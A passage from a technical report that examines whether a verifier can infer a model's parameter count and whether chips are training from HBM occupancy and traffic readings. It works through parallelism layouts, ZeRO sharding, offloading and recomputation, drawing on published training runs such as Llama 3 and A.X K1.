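| ZeRO stage 3, or full sharding | A share of everything | 16N/R |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | 16N/t |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | 16N/p |
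| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts, and all of the other parts | 16(S + X/e) |

Operators usually combine several methods. For example, a group of t × p chips can hold one copy of the model, while R such groups process different text and split the optimizer state among themselves using ZeRO stage 1. Each chip then holds (4N + 12N/R) / tp bytes.

For long texts, operators often add context parallelism, which gives each chip a different section of the same text. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) notes that this divides the activations but not the parameters or gradients. Tensor parallelism can instead divide the parameters while every chip stores the same activations. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example of a 100-billion-parameter model on groups of 16 GPUs, saving only one activation per layer for each token takes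 up about 33 GB on every GPU, or about 2 GB if the activations are divided among the group.

Keeping a pipeline's chips busy can also raise memory use. Some chips sit idle while they wait for work from other stages, and one way to avoid this is to start new work before the latest parameter update is ready. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* and reached the same final loss as with an ordinary pipeline. Their method keeps one extra copy of the parameters on the same chips, which would raise the standard count from 16 bytes per parameter to 18 if the copy is stored in 16 bits.

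### Reading a single chip

With full sharding, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 17.5 GB per chip on 64 chips, 2.2 GB on 512 and 0.27 GB on 4,096. A verifier who read 17.5 GB on one chip and assumed the chip held a whole model in training would estimate 1.1 billion parameters.

Larger models can also produce smaller readings. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters takes 15.6 GB per chip when fully sharded across 1,024 chips, less than the 17.5 GB per chip that the 70-billion-parameter model takes when trained on 64. Inference can match either figure. For example, if eight chips use tensor parallelism to run the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each also holds 17.5 GB of parameters.

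Chips in a large training job are rarely this empty, because operators use the freed memory to process more text at once, which fills it with activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that, as a result, doubling the number of GPUs within a range of 64 to 400 made training a 60-billion-parameter model more than twice as fast. A chip in a 4,096-chip job could therefore be almost full while only 0.27 GB of its memory held training state.

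Full sharding also creates temporary copies. A chip has to assemble all of a layer's parameters before using it, and afterwards it discards the parts it doesn't own. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* accounts for these copies by adding the size of one layer to each chip's share, or two layers if the chip fetches the next one in advance. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, one layer takes up about 1.75 GB at 16 bits. If the training state is split across 4,096 chips, that is more than six times each chip's permanent share.

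The temporary copy could help a verifier, because its size doesn't depend on the number of chips. If live data rose and fell by 1.75 GB as the chip moved through the layers, a verifier who knew the model had 80 layers could calculate 80 × 1.75 / 2 = 70 billion parameters. But current hardware counters don't measure live data.

### Adding up all the chips

A verifier could account for the splitting by adding up the readings from every chip in the job. This works for a fully sharded model, whose training state totals 1,120 GB on any number of chips, as long as the verifier excludes the temporary copies of assembled layers. If all 4,096 chips held one assembled layer at the same moment, these copies would add about 7,200 GB.

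The sum is much less reliable when chips hold permanent copies. Suppose the operator uses tensor parallelism in groups of eight chips and shares only the optimizer state and full-precision parameters among the groups. Each group then has its own working parameters and gradients, which take up 280 GB, while all the groups together hold one set of everything else, which takes up 840 GB. On 64 chips there are eight groups, so the total is

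8 × 280 + 840 = 3,080 GB

On 512 chips there are 64 groups, and the total is 18,760 GB.

| Chips | Fully sharded, per chip | Fully sharded, sum | Groups of eight, per chip | Groups of eight, sum | Parameters implied by the last column at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17.5 GB | 1,120 GB | 48.1 GB | 3,080 GB | 193 billion |
| 512 | 2.2 GB | 1,120 GB | 36.6 GB | 18,760 GB | 1.2 trillion |
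| 4,096 | 0.27 GB | 1,120 GB | 35.2 GB | 144,200 GB | 9 trillion |

The model has 70 billion parameters in every row. With groups of eight, adding chips hardly changes the reading on each chip, because most of that reading comes from the group's own copy of the parameters and gradients. The sum across all chips grows almost in proportion to their number, so a verifier who looks at the sum could easily mistake a larger cluster for a larger model.

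### Layouts of real training runs

Developers choose a layout mainly for speed, within the limits of memory. The 2024 work on memory estimation found that the fastest layouts generally split the model only as much as needed to avoid running out of memory. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, advises developers to consider turning off pipeline parallelism when they have enough GPU memory and a small batch. An operator who moves the same model from H100s to chips with more memory may therefore split it across smaller groups of chips and hold more copies.

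*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run close in size to the example above. The run trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with 8-way tensor and 4-way pipeline parallelism. Each copy of the model occupied a group of 32 GPUs, so there were 15 copies. By the standard account, a single copy of the training state takes 1,040 GB. The total across all 480 GPUs would be 4,680 GB if the groups shared one copy of the optimizer state and full-precision parameters, and 15,600 GB if each group had its own. A verifier that knew there were 15 copies would still be uncertain by a factor of more than three, unless it also knew which data had been copied across the groups.

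Meta used larger groups for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it combined 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, so each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s. Meta split the gradients, optimizer state and parameters among the groups. Once a GPU had assembled the parameters for the forward pass, it kept them for the backward pass to avoid collecting them again.

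While the assembled parameters are in memory, the standard account gives these figures:

| GPUs | Copies of the working parameters | Training state per GPU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 7.0 GB | 57.5 TB |
| 16,384 | 128 | 6.7 GB | 109 TB |

One copy of the training state would take 6.5 TB. Dividing the two sums by 16 bytes per parameter gives estimates of 3.6 trillion and 6.8 trillion parameters.

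Meta later trained the model on longer texts, still on 16,384 GPUs, and added 16-way context parallelism. Sixteen groups of GPUs worked on different sections of the same text, and each group needed its own copy of the assembled parameters. With 8-way data parallelism, there were still 128 copies. A verifier might conclude that there were only eight, because Meta lists only 8-way data parallelism for this stage.

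The way a model is split across chips can change during training, and the readings can change with it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that their developers fully sharded for most of training. For longer texts, they added context parallelism, sharding the parameters among the data-parallel chips but copying them across the context-parallel ones. PyTorch's version of this arrangement also copies the gradients and optimizer state.

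The largest model in the family has 375 billion parameters, so its training state should total about 6 TB at first. For texts of 512,000 tokens, the developers used 4-way context parallelism, which would raise the total to 24 TB. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they went from one copy of the training state to 16, which would raise the total from 0.5 TB to 8.2 TB. The smaller model would then take up more memory than the largest one had at first.

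An operator can also change the number of copies by adding chips. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, using 16-way pipeline and 8-way expert parallelism. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting on 1,024 H200s and expanding to 1,536 after several days to stay on schedule. This increased the number of copies of each expert from 8 to 12.

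SK Telecom compares its memory savings to those of ZeRO stage 2, which copies only the working parameters. On that basis, the training state would have grown from about 17 TB to 22 TB. A verifier who watched only the total would have inferred that the number of parameters had risen by 28%, although the model had not changed.

A single run can also hold more copies of some parameters than of others. DeepSeek trained V4 mostly with Muon, which needs whole matrices to calculate an update, so engineers can't divide its optimizer state as finely as Adam's. *DeepSeek-V4* reports limiting how many chips share the optimizer state for the parts of the model outside the experts. When a job has more chips than the limit, the extra groups repeat the same updates and need their own copies of that state. The experts have no such limit. DeepSeek also pads the data on some chips to equalize their loads,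 which usually adds less than 10%.

Chips within one copy can also hold different amounts of data. In Llama 3's pipeline, the first stage needed more memory because it held the table that converts tokens into numbers and stored activations for several micro-batches while it waited for later stages. Meta removed one layer from each end of the pipeline to balance the work. The training state that each GPU saved for recovery ranged from 1 MB to 4 GB. A verifier who extrapolated from a few chips to the whole cluster could therefore be far from the true total.

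### Experts on many chips

A mixture-of-experts model can have a very large total number of parameters while each chip holds only a small fraction of them. A.X K2, SK Telecom's next model, has 688 billion parameters. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), 60 of its layers contain 256 experts each, apart from one that every token uses. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The total in these experts is

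60 × 256 × 44 million ≈ 676 billion

All the other parts together have only about 12 billion parameters, or 2% of the model.

If an operator divided these experts among 64 chips, each chip would hold four experts per layer, or about 10.6 billion parameters, along with its own copy of the remaining 12 billion. Those 12 billion are 2% of the model's parameters, but they would take up about half the memory that each chip uses for parameters. Across the 64 chips, the verifier would count about 1.4 trillion parameters, twice the true number, even though no two chips held the same expert.

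Developers of the largest models usually combine expert parallelism with a pipeline, which also divides the parts outside the experts. According to the technical report quoted on the reference page *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI used 16-way pipeline and 16-way expert parallelism for this 1.04-trillion-parameter model, so one copy of the experts occupied 256 GPUs. The layout works on any multiple of 32 servers. Moonshot used ZeRO stage 1, so 2,048 GPUs would hold eight copies of every expert's working parameters and gradients.

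*Dion3* (2026), a study of faster optimizers, works through the same layout for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model of about the same size. Each GPU in the first pipeline stage holds 216 expert matrices, which no other GPU in its 256-GPU group holds. These matrices contain about 3.2 billion parameters, or 0.3% of the model.

Adding experts along with chips can double a model's size without changing the average number of parameters per chip. *Piper* (2026), a system for training mixture-of-experts models, demonstrates this with a 10-billion-parameter design. The model has 862 billion parameters with 128 experts on 512 GPUs, and 1.7 trillion with 256 experts on 1,024 GPUs, which is about 1.7 billion per GPU in both cases. The number of active parameters hardly changes either, because each token still uses the same number of experts.

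### Which splits divide traffic and which repeat it

Tensor and pipeline parallelism divide parameter reads the same way they divide occupancy. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the model, each reads only that eighth per pass, and together they read the model once. Data parallelism repeats the reads, because the chips holding each copy of the model must read all of its parameters to process their own text.

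Full sharding divides the stored parameters among the chips, but each chip still reads the whole model in both the forward and backward passes because it runs its own text through every layer. Each chip also has to write the parameters it receives from other chips into its own HBM before it can use them.

The table compares four ways of training the 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips. It covers only the 16-bit working parameters, for one forward and one backward pass.

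| Layout | Stored on each chip | Read by each chip | Written by each chip for temporary copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy on every chip | 140 GB | 280 GB | None |
| Full sharding across 64 chips | 2.2 GB | 280 GB | 276 GB |
| Groups of eight with tensor parallelism | 17.5 GB | 35 GB | None |
| Groups of eight with tensor parallelism, fully sharded across the groups | 2.2 GB | 35 GB | 31 GB |

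Two of these layouts have the same occupancy, but one has eight times the parameter reads of the other. The largest K2-Horizon model used the last layout, with many more chips.

Traffic can be a more useful signal than occupancy for a fully sharded model. On 4,096 chips, each chip permanently holds 0.27 GB of the training state but still reads 140 GB of parameters in each pass. A verifier who could separate these reads from the rest of the traffic, and count the passes, could estimate 70 billion parameters from a single chip. The verifier would also have to know whether the operator used tensor parallelism, because with groups of eight chips the same method would give 8.75 billion.

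The temporary copies make total traffic harder to predict. In the earlier example of a training step with 488 sequences, eight groups of eight chips read 137 TB of parameters out of a minimum total of 455 TB. If the operator instead fully sharded the model across all 64 chips and gave each chip its own sequences, the total parameter reads would stay the same, but writing the temporary copies would add about 135 TB, or 30% of the original total. Each chip would also need enough memory for the activations of a whole sequence. An operator who keeps the assembled parameters between the two passes, as Meta did, avoids about half of these writes but uses more memory.

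Communication between chips also adds HBM traffic, because a chip generally reads data from HBM before sending it and writes the data it receives to HBM. For a model with 70 billion parameters on eight chips, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives 245 GB of communication per chip per step when each chip holds a full copy of the model, and 368 GB when the model is fully sharded across the chips. These figures cover exchanges of parameters and gradients and assume one micro-batch per step.

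When training uses full copies of the model, every copy repeats the whole Adam update, which moves 28 bytes per parameter. All three stages of ZeRO divide the update among chips, so each chip moves less data as the cluster grows. On 4,096 chips, the update for the 70-billion-parameter model moves about 0.5 GB per chip. An H100 can do that in 0.14 ms, so even a counter sampled every 10 ms would be very unlikely to reveal it.

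During inference, if eight chips use tensor parallelism to run the same model, each reads 17.5 GB of parameters per decode step. The total is 140 GB, the same as on a single chip with enough memory. If the operator runs a second copy to serve more users, one decode step on each copy brings the total to 280 GB. With expert parallelism, each chip reads its own experts and its own copy of everything else. In the 64-chip example for A.X K2, a training pass that uses every expert therefore reads about 1.4 trillion parameters across the chips.

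### What the verifier needs to know

A verifier has to know which chips belong to the same job before correcting the sum. Eight separate 70-billion-parameter models, each fully sharded across 64 chips, use 17.5 GB per chip and 8,960 GB in total. A single 560-billion-parameter model, fully sharded across all 512 chips, gives the same readings. Shared clusters are common, and the K2-Horizon developers trained on one that also ran other work. The set of chips in a job can also change when operators add chips, as SK Telecom did, or restart after hardware faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

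The verifier also has to know how many copies exist and which data they include. If the chips hold c bytes per parameter in each of R copies, and share one set of the remaining 16 − c bytes, then

N = sum / (cR + 16 − c)

Here c is 16 for full copies, 4 for ZeRO stage 1, 2 for stage 2 and 0 for full sharding. The table applies this to 512 chips whose training state totals 18,760 GB, or 36.6 GB per chip.

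| Layout | Copies | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharding | 1 | 1.2 trillion |
| ZeRO stage 1 with groups of 64 chips | 8 | 426 billion |
| ZeRO stage 1 with groups of 8 chips | 64 | 70 billion |
| Full copies in groups of 8 chips | 64 | 18 billion |

All four layouts fit on H100s, at least before counting activations. The highest estimate is 64 times the lowest, a much wider range than not knowing the optimizer produces.

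Copies can only make a model look larger than it is, so a verifier who knows nothing about them can still use the sum to set an upper limit on N, provided the job keeps all its training state in HBM and the verifier has counted every chip. In this example, the limit is 1.2 trillion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.8 trillion at the more cautious figure of 5 bytes. That might be enough to check a cap on very large models, but it would do little to confirm that an operator was training the 70-billion-parameter model it had declared.

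Network traffic could help the verifier narrow the possibilities. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that the K2-Horizon developers kept each tensor-parallel group within one eight-GPU server. Meta also placed tensor-parallel chips closest together and data-parallel groups farthest apart. Measuring which chips exchange data, and how much, might therefore show where one copy of the model ends and the next begins. But engineers choose these layouts for speed, and an operator willing to train more slowly could use a different one.

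Comparing the contents of memory would provide more direct evidence. In ordinary data-parallel training, chips with the same part of the model hold the same parameter values. The hashes in Shavit's proposal could reveal these duplicates if the verifier hashed matching blocks of parameters on different chips. Occupancy and traffic counters can't reveal them, because two chips with the same number of bytes in use may hold identical data or different parts of the model.

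## How offloading and recomputation change the readings

Total HBM occupancy across a job's chips gives an upper limit on model size only if all the training state is in HBM. Offloading moves part of that state to the host computer's memory, which is slower but larger and cheaper. For an H200 server, *MegaTrain* puts host memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte and HBM at about $20. Activation recomputation also lowers HBM occupancy. Common training software supports both techniques, and people use them mainly to train larger models on the chips they have.

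### Moving the optimizer to the host

Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) worked out in *ZeRO-Offload* which parts of the training state could leave the chip with the least slowdown. The arithmetic in the forward and backward passes is proportional to both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so these passes have to stay on the GPU. The Adam update does only a few operations per parameter, however many tokens the step contains, so the host's CPU can handle it, and the data that only the update uses can stay in host memory.

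In each step, the GPU runs the forward and backward passes with its 16-bit parameters and sends the gradients to the host as it calculates them. The CPU updates the full-precision parameters and Adam's averages, then sends new 16-bit parameters back. This removes 12 of the standard 16 bytes per parameter from HBM, or 14 if the gradients are removed too. The link between the host and the GPU carries 4 bytes per parameter per step, 2 in each direction. Ren and colleagues showed that no other way of moving whole categories of training state off the GPU needs less traffic over this link.

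For a model with 70 billion parameters, HBM then holds 140 GB instead of 1,120 GB, not counting activations. The same model also takes up 140 GB for 16-bit inference. If each step has several micro-batches, accumulating the gradients in HBM raises the total to 280 GB, while accumulating them on the host requires sending gradients across the link after every micro-batch.

The change also cuts the update's HBM traffic from 28 bytes per parameter to 4 (from 1.96 TB to 0.28 TB for this model), because the GPU only has to read each gradient to send it and write each new parameter when it arrives. This makes it even harder for a verifier to estimate N from the update.

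### Streaming layers through the chip

The 16-bit parameters can leave HBM as well. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, kept all the training state in host memory or on solid-state disks and brought in parameters only when the GPU was about to use them. The GPU needs room for at least the largest single matrix and its gradient. In a GPT-style layer, that matrix has 4h² parameters, where h is the hidden dimension, so at two bytes each for parameter and gradient the minimum is

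4h² × (2 + 2) = 16h² bytes

In an example with about a trillion parameters and a hidden dimension of 25,600, the minimum is 10.5 GB. The full training state takes about 20 TB, counting 20 bytes per parameter, which includes a second, 32-bit copy of each gradient. The software can lower the minimum further by cutting a large matrix into tiles and bringing them in one at a time.

Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, give a general limit for a GPU that trains this way:

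HBM needed ≤ c₁P + c₂KA + W

P is the size in bytes of the largest layer's parameters, and A is the most memory that any one layer needs for activations and workspace. K is the number of layers between the activations that the GPU keeps, W is other workspace, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. For example, the GPU usually needs two parameter buffers so that it can fetch one layer while computing another.

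The formula does not include the total number of parameters. A transformer's parameter count grows with the number of layers times h², but the size of one layer grows only with h². An engineer can therefore add layers without needing more HBM for parameters.

*MegaTrain*, from nearly the same team, tested this on a GH200, an Nvidia product that joins an H100-class GPU to a CPU. Increasing a model from 28 to 180 layers raised its size from 7.6 billion to 43.0 billion parameters. The memory allocated on the GPU stayed at 3.83 GB, so the allocation per parameter fell from 0.5 bytes to 0.09. A verifier who assumed 16 bytes per parameter would estimate 240 million parameters at every depth. Making the layers five times as wide, with the number of layers fixed, raised the allocation to 53.6 GB.

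When a chip trains this way, its memory usually doesn't look empty, because the operator fills the freed space with activations from larger batches. The researchers also trained three Qwen2.5 models on an A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of ordinary graphics memory, using the largest batch that fit.

| Parameters | Sequences per batch | GPU memory used | Host memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 15 | 46.7 GB | 38.3 GB |
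| 7 billion | 12 | 44.7 GB | 56.7 GB |
| 14 billion | 9 | 44.6 GB | 104.1 GB |

GPU memory use fell slightly as the model grew almost fivefold, but host memory use rose. On the GH200, it went from 115 GB at 10.9 billion parameters to 418 GB at 43.0 billion. That is about 10 bytes per parameter, somewhat less than the 12 that Yuan and colleagues give as the minimum for this kind of training. A verifier could therefore learn more about the size of such a model from host memory than from HBM, though the estimate would not be very precise and the operator controls the host.

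### Models larger than the memory limit

Early offloading systems relied on the slow PCIe link. Nvidia's GH200 replaces it with a link that can carry 450 GB/s in each direction, about seven times as much as an H100's PCIe link. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) redesigns optimizer offloading for this chip and can also move the 16-bit parameters to the host when activations need the space.

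The table compares the largest models these systems could train with the limits a verifier would calculate from total HBM. The cautious 5-byte limit is based on the most compact published version of Adam.

| Source | Chips | Total HBM | Limit at 16 bytes per parameter | Limit at 5 bytes per parameter | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 1 V100 | 32 GB | 2 billion | 6.4 billion | 13 billion |
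| Ren and colleagues | 16 V100s | 512 GB | 32 billion | 102 billion | 70 billion |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues (*ZeRO-Infinity*) | 16 V100s | 512 GB | 32 billion | 102 billion | 1 trillion |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues (*ZeRO-Infinity*) | 512 V100s | 16.4 TB | 1 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Lian and colleagues | 1 GH200 | 96 GB | 6 billion | 19 billion | 25 billion |
| Lian and colleagues | 16 GH200s | 1.5 TB | 96 billion | 307 billion | 200 billion |
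| *MegaTrain* | 1 H200 | 141 GB | 8.8 billion | 28 billion | 120 billion |

Every model exceeds the 16-byte limit, and five of the seven exceed even the 5-byte limit. In the most extreme case, the parameters alone would take up 64 TB at 16 bits each, four times the HBM of all 512 GPUs. The new limit is the size of the host's memory or disks. The H200 server had 1.5 TB of host memory, enough for 120 billion parameters at 12 bytes each (1.44 TB).

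These results show that the software can run training steps on a model of a given size, but training a useful model takes far more computation. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 20-trillion-parameter model on 512 V100s at 34 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. At that speed, training it on 300 billion tokens, the number used to train GPT-3, would take about 65 years.

Offloaded training often ran at good speeds for the hardware. Ren and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on one V100 at 40 trillion FLOP per second. Without offloading, the same GPU could hold at most 1.4 billion parameters and reached 30 trillion. *ZeRO-Infinity* reached 43 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for a 10-trillion-parameter model with its training state on disks, compared with about 70 trillion in a test that left out communication beyond the GPU. Speed dropped to 34 trillion for the larger model because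 a shortage of host memory forced the researchers to use very small batches.

### Discarding and recalculating activations

Offloading the training state leaves activations in HBM, where they can take up most of the memory when the texts are long. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought activation recomputation to deep learning from automatic differentiation, an older field.

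In full recomputation, the chip usually keeps only the input to each layer. This takes 2sbh bytes per layer, with s, b and h as in the activation formula. For the earlier 80-layer example with one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the total is

2 × 8,192 × 1 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 11 GB

As the backward pass reaches each layer, the chip reruns that layer's forward pass and briefly holds all its activations, which adds 2.3 GB. The peak is therefore about 13 GB, compared with 183 GB when the chip stores everything except attention scores.

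Full recomputation saves memory but adds a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so training compute rises from 6ND to about 8ND. A verifier who counts operations on the chip and divides by 6N will overestimate training tokens by a third. For a model the size of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the estimate would be 400 billion. Full recomputation could also push a run that needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula past the EU's threshold of 10^25, if a regulator counted every operation.

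Korthikanti and colleagues measured how much time recomputation adds on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. Full recomputation raised the combined time for the forward and backward passes from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds, or 39%. They expected 33%, but the percentage was higher because the chips already did some communication during the backward pass, which shortened the time without recomputation.

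Selective recomputation, which discards only the attention scores and related values, adds much less overhead. For MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, it reduces activation memory by 65% and adds 1.6% to the arithmetic. The figures for GPT-3 are similar. In the test on the smaller model, selective recomputation added 7% to the time per layer. Sequence parallelism, which splits activations among chips where tensor parallelism would otherwise copy them to every chip, reduced this overhead to 4%.

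The overhead was even smaller for larger models. At 530 billion and a trillion parameters, the combined method added 2% to the time per layer, compared with 36% for full recomputation. On 512 A100s, a complete training step for the trillion-parameter model took 71.5 seconds with the combined method and 94.4 seconds with full recomputation.

Operators can also choose other parts to discard. When SK Telecom trained A.X K1, for example, it recalculated one of the matrix multiplications in attention and the feed-forward layers, because these accounted for most of the activation memory. It didn't recalculate everything because, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, doing so had slowed training by several tens of percent in preliminary tests. A verifier who knows only that an operator uses recomputation therefore doesn't know how much activation memory to expect.

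Offloading and recomputation can greatly change the number of bytes per parameter. For Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives 7,290 GB for parameters, gradients and optimizer state, and 5,575 GB for activations with a text of about 8,000 tokens. Attention scores make up an estimated nine tenths of those activations, based on the formula by Korthikanti and colleagues. The table uses the same formula to estimate the activations that remain after recomputation. In the last row, the 4,860 GB of optimizer state, which includes the full-precision parameters, is also moved to the host.

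| Method | Activations | Total in HBM | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stored | 5,575 GB | 12,865 GB | 32 |
| Attention scores recalculated | about 575 GB | 7,865 GB | 19 |
| Full recomputation | about 40 GB | 7,330 GB | 18 |
| Full recomputation and optimizer offloading | about 40 GB | 2,470 GB | 6 |

The operator could thus cut the total by a factor of five without changing the model, the text or the result of the training.

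### What still passes through HBM

Traffic is harder to reduce than occupancy. A GPU that streams its parameters from the host normally writes them to HBM when they arrive and reads them when it uses them. With full recomputation, it does this three times per micro-batch: for the forward pass, for recalculating activations, and for the backward pass. At 2 bytes per write and 2 per read, that is 12 bytes per parameter. Writing the gradient and reading it to send it to the host adds 4 bytes. The total of 16 bytes is twice the minimum for a model that stays in HBM and trains without recomputation.

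Recomputation adds traffic even without offloading. In the earlier example, 64 H100s in groups of eight trained a 70-billion-parameter model, and a step of 4 million tokens moved at least 455 TB. Full recomputation would raise parameter reads from 137 to 205 TB. Activation traffic would rise from 179 to about 273 TB, because the chips write most activations in both forward passes. Total traffic would rise 36%, to about 617 TB.

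Recomputation would hardly change the reading on a counter that records bytes per second, however, because the step also takes about a third longer. The chips move 617 TB in 88 seconds instead of 455 TB in 66 seconds, so the rate across the cluster rises only from 6.9 to 7.0 TB/s.

The extra traffic can also disappear if the operator uses the freed memory for larger micro-batches. Each group of eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM, and the training state takes 385 GB when the groups share the optimizer state. With all activations except attention scores stored, one sequence brings the total to 568 GB, and a second doesn't fit. With full recomputation, eight sequences fit in about 489 GB. The chips then read the parameters and add up gradients an eighth as often, so the minimum traffic falls to about 318 TB per step, below the original 455 TB.

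Operators can also send activations to the host instead of discarding them. In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only layer inputs, in host memory. In their tests, the transfers slowed training by up to a factor of 1.2 for models with small hidden dimensions and had little effect when the hidden dimension was 32,000 or more.

The next table summarizes the effects for standard Adam. Byte figures are per parameter unless otherwise noted, and traffic figures exclude activations.

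| Technique | Occupancy | HBM traffic | Training FLOP | Host-link traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 bytes, plus all activations | 8 bytes per micro-batch and 28 per step | 6ND | None |
| Optimizer offloading | 2 to 4 bytes, plus all activations | The 28 bytes per step fall to about 4 | 6ND | 4 bytes per step, or more if gradients go after each micro-batch |
| Streaming layers, with full recomputation | A few layers, plus layer inputs | 16 bytes per micro-batch | 8ND | 8 bytes per micro-batch |
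| Selective recomputation of attention scores | 16 bytes, plus 30–35% of activations | Parameter traffic unchanged | 1.6–2.7% more in two large models | None |
| Full recomputation | 16 bytes, plus layer inputs and one layer's activations | 10 bytes per micro-batch and 28 per step | 8ND | None |
| Offloading layer inputs, with full recomputation | 16 bytes, plus one layer's activations | As for full recomputation | 8ND | Layer inputs once in each direction |

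Parameters usually have to pass through HBM, but GPUs can also read host memory directly, without first copying the data to their own memory. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this feature for training in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*. Their software runs some layers from host memory while it copies other layers to the GPU. In one version, the GPU also writes gradients straight to the host.

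An HBM counter would miss these transfers, although a counter on the host link would record them. The method made offloaded training up to 1.68 times as fast. But direct access helped mainly with layers that do little arithmetic for their size, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers. In tests on BERT-base, which has only 110 million parameters, the linear layers ran more slowly from host memory. These layers hold most of a large language model's parameters, so an operator who ran a whole large model this way would probably lose a lot of speed.

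### What the slowdown means for a large run

Some measurements suggest that offloading may be too slow for serious training. Lian and colleagues found that with the original ZeRO-Offload software, a GH200's GPU was idle for 40–50% of each step. Yao and colleagues measured average GPU utilization of 63% when they trained GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload, compared with over 80% when everything stayed on the GPU. If a GPU is idle half the time, a run that would otherwise take 90 days takes 180.

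But much of this idle time comes from training on one or a few chips with little text per step. Offloading time depends on the number of parameters, while the time for the two passes also grows with the number of tokens. In the 64-chip example, each H100 handles a 64th of the update, so it sends 2.2 GB of gradients and receives 2.2 GB of parameters per step. At 64 GB/s in each direction, the two transfers take about 0.07 seconds in total.

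The CPU's work takes longer. Eight H100s usually share one host, which would have to update 8.75 billion parameters and move about 245 GB in its memory. At 200 GB/s, the bandwidth *MegaTrain* gives for an H200's host memory, this takes 1.2 seconds. The rest of the step takes 66 seconds, so optimizer offloading would add about 2% to the step time. Using more chips and hosts shortens both parts by the same factor.

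Streaming whole layers needs more care, because every micro-batch repeats the transfers. In the forward pass, a chip receives 2 bytes per parameter and does 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the transfer if

tokens per micro-batch ≥ F / L

where F is the chip's actual speed in FLOP per second and L is the link's bandwidth in bytes per second. The size of the model cancels out. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, a chip needs about 6,250 tokens with an H100's PCIe link, but only about 900 with the GH200's faster one. To leave some margin, Lian and colleagues recommend at least four sequences of 1,024 tokens on the GH200.

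On a large cluster, 6,250 tokens per chip could add up to more text than the operator wants in one step. *ZeRO-Infinity* avoids this by having each GPU fetch only a share of each layer from the host. The GPUs then exchange shares over the much faster network between them, so the bandwidth available for offloading grows with the number of GPUs.

Closely linked CPUs and GPUs have made offloading faster, especially for small jobs. On a single GH200, Lian and colleagues trained models up to 67% faster with offloading than with everything on the GPU. The CPU updated parameters while the GPU was still working on the backward pass, and the HBM this freed allowed larger batches without recomputation. Their software starts each update before it has checked all the gradients, and reverses the update if a check fails. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, it reversed updates in 0.12% of steps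 after the first thousand.

They also found it faster to send 32-bit numbers across the link, because the GPU converts between formats more quickly than the CPU. Doing so raises host-link traffic from 4 to 8 bytes per parameter per step, so a verifier who estimated N from that traffic would also need to know the format.

The faster link isn't essential if batches are large. On an A100 with an ordinary PCIe link, *MegaTrain* reached 128 trillion FLOP per second (41% of the chip's theoretical maximum) with a 7-billion-parameter model and 114 trillion (37%) with a 32-billion-parameter model. Both figures are respectable for any kind of training. ZeRO's layer offloading reached only 36 trillion with the smaller model and ran out of memory with the larger one, so the results depended heavily on the quality of the software.

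Offloading doesn't reduce the arithmetic that training requires. *MegaTrain* reports a sustained rate of about 250 trillion FLOP per second when training a 32-billion-parameter model on a GH200. At that rate, one chip would need almost 1,300 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and an operator would need about 5,100 chips to reach it in 90 days. With 80 GB of HBM each, those chips could together hold the standard training state for a model with 25 trillion parameters.

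An operator with enough chips for a run of that size would therefore rarely need to offload the training state to make it fit. Korthikanti and colleagues considered such methods less efficient than splitting the model across many GPUs, and better suited to fine-tuning with limited hardware. Recomputation is more likely in large runs, since it frees memory for longer texts and larger micro-batches. But a verifier can't assume that an operator would avoid optimizer offloading for the sake of speed, because it may slow training by only about 2%.

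## Whether memory readings separate training from inference

The estimates of model size so far have mostly depended on knowing whether the chips were training. A verifier might be able to learn this from memory readings if training holds more data per parameter than inference, writes more relative to what it reads, and repeats a regular cycle. These premises are usually true when the choice is between training a whole model in the standard way and writing answers for a few users, but they are less reliable for other common workloads.

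### More data per parameter

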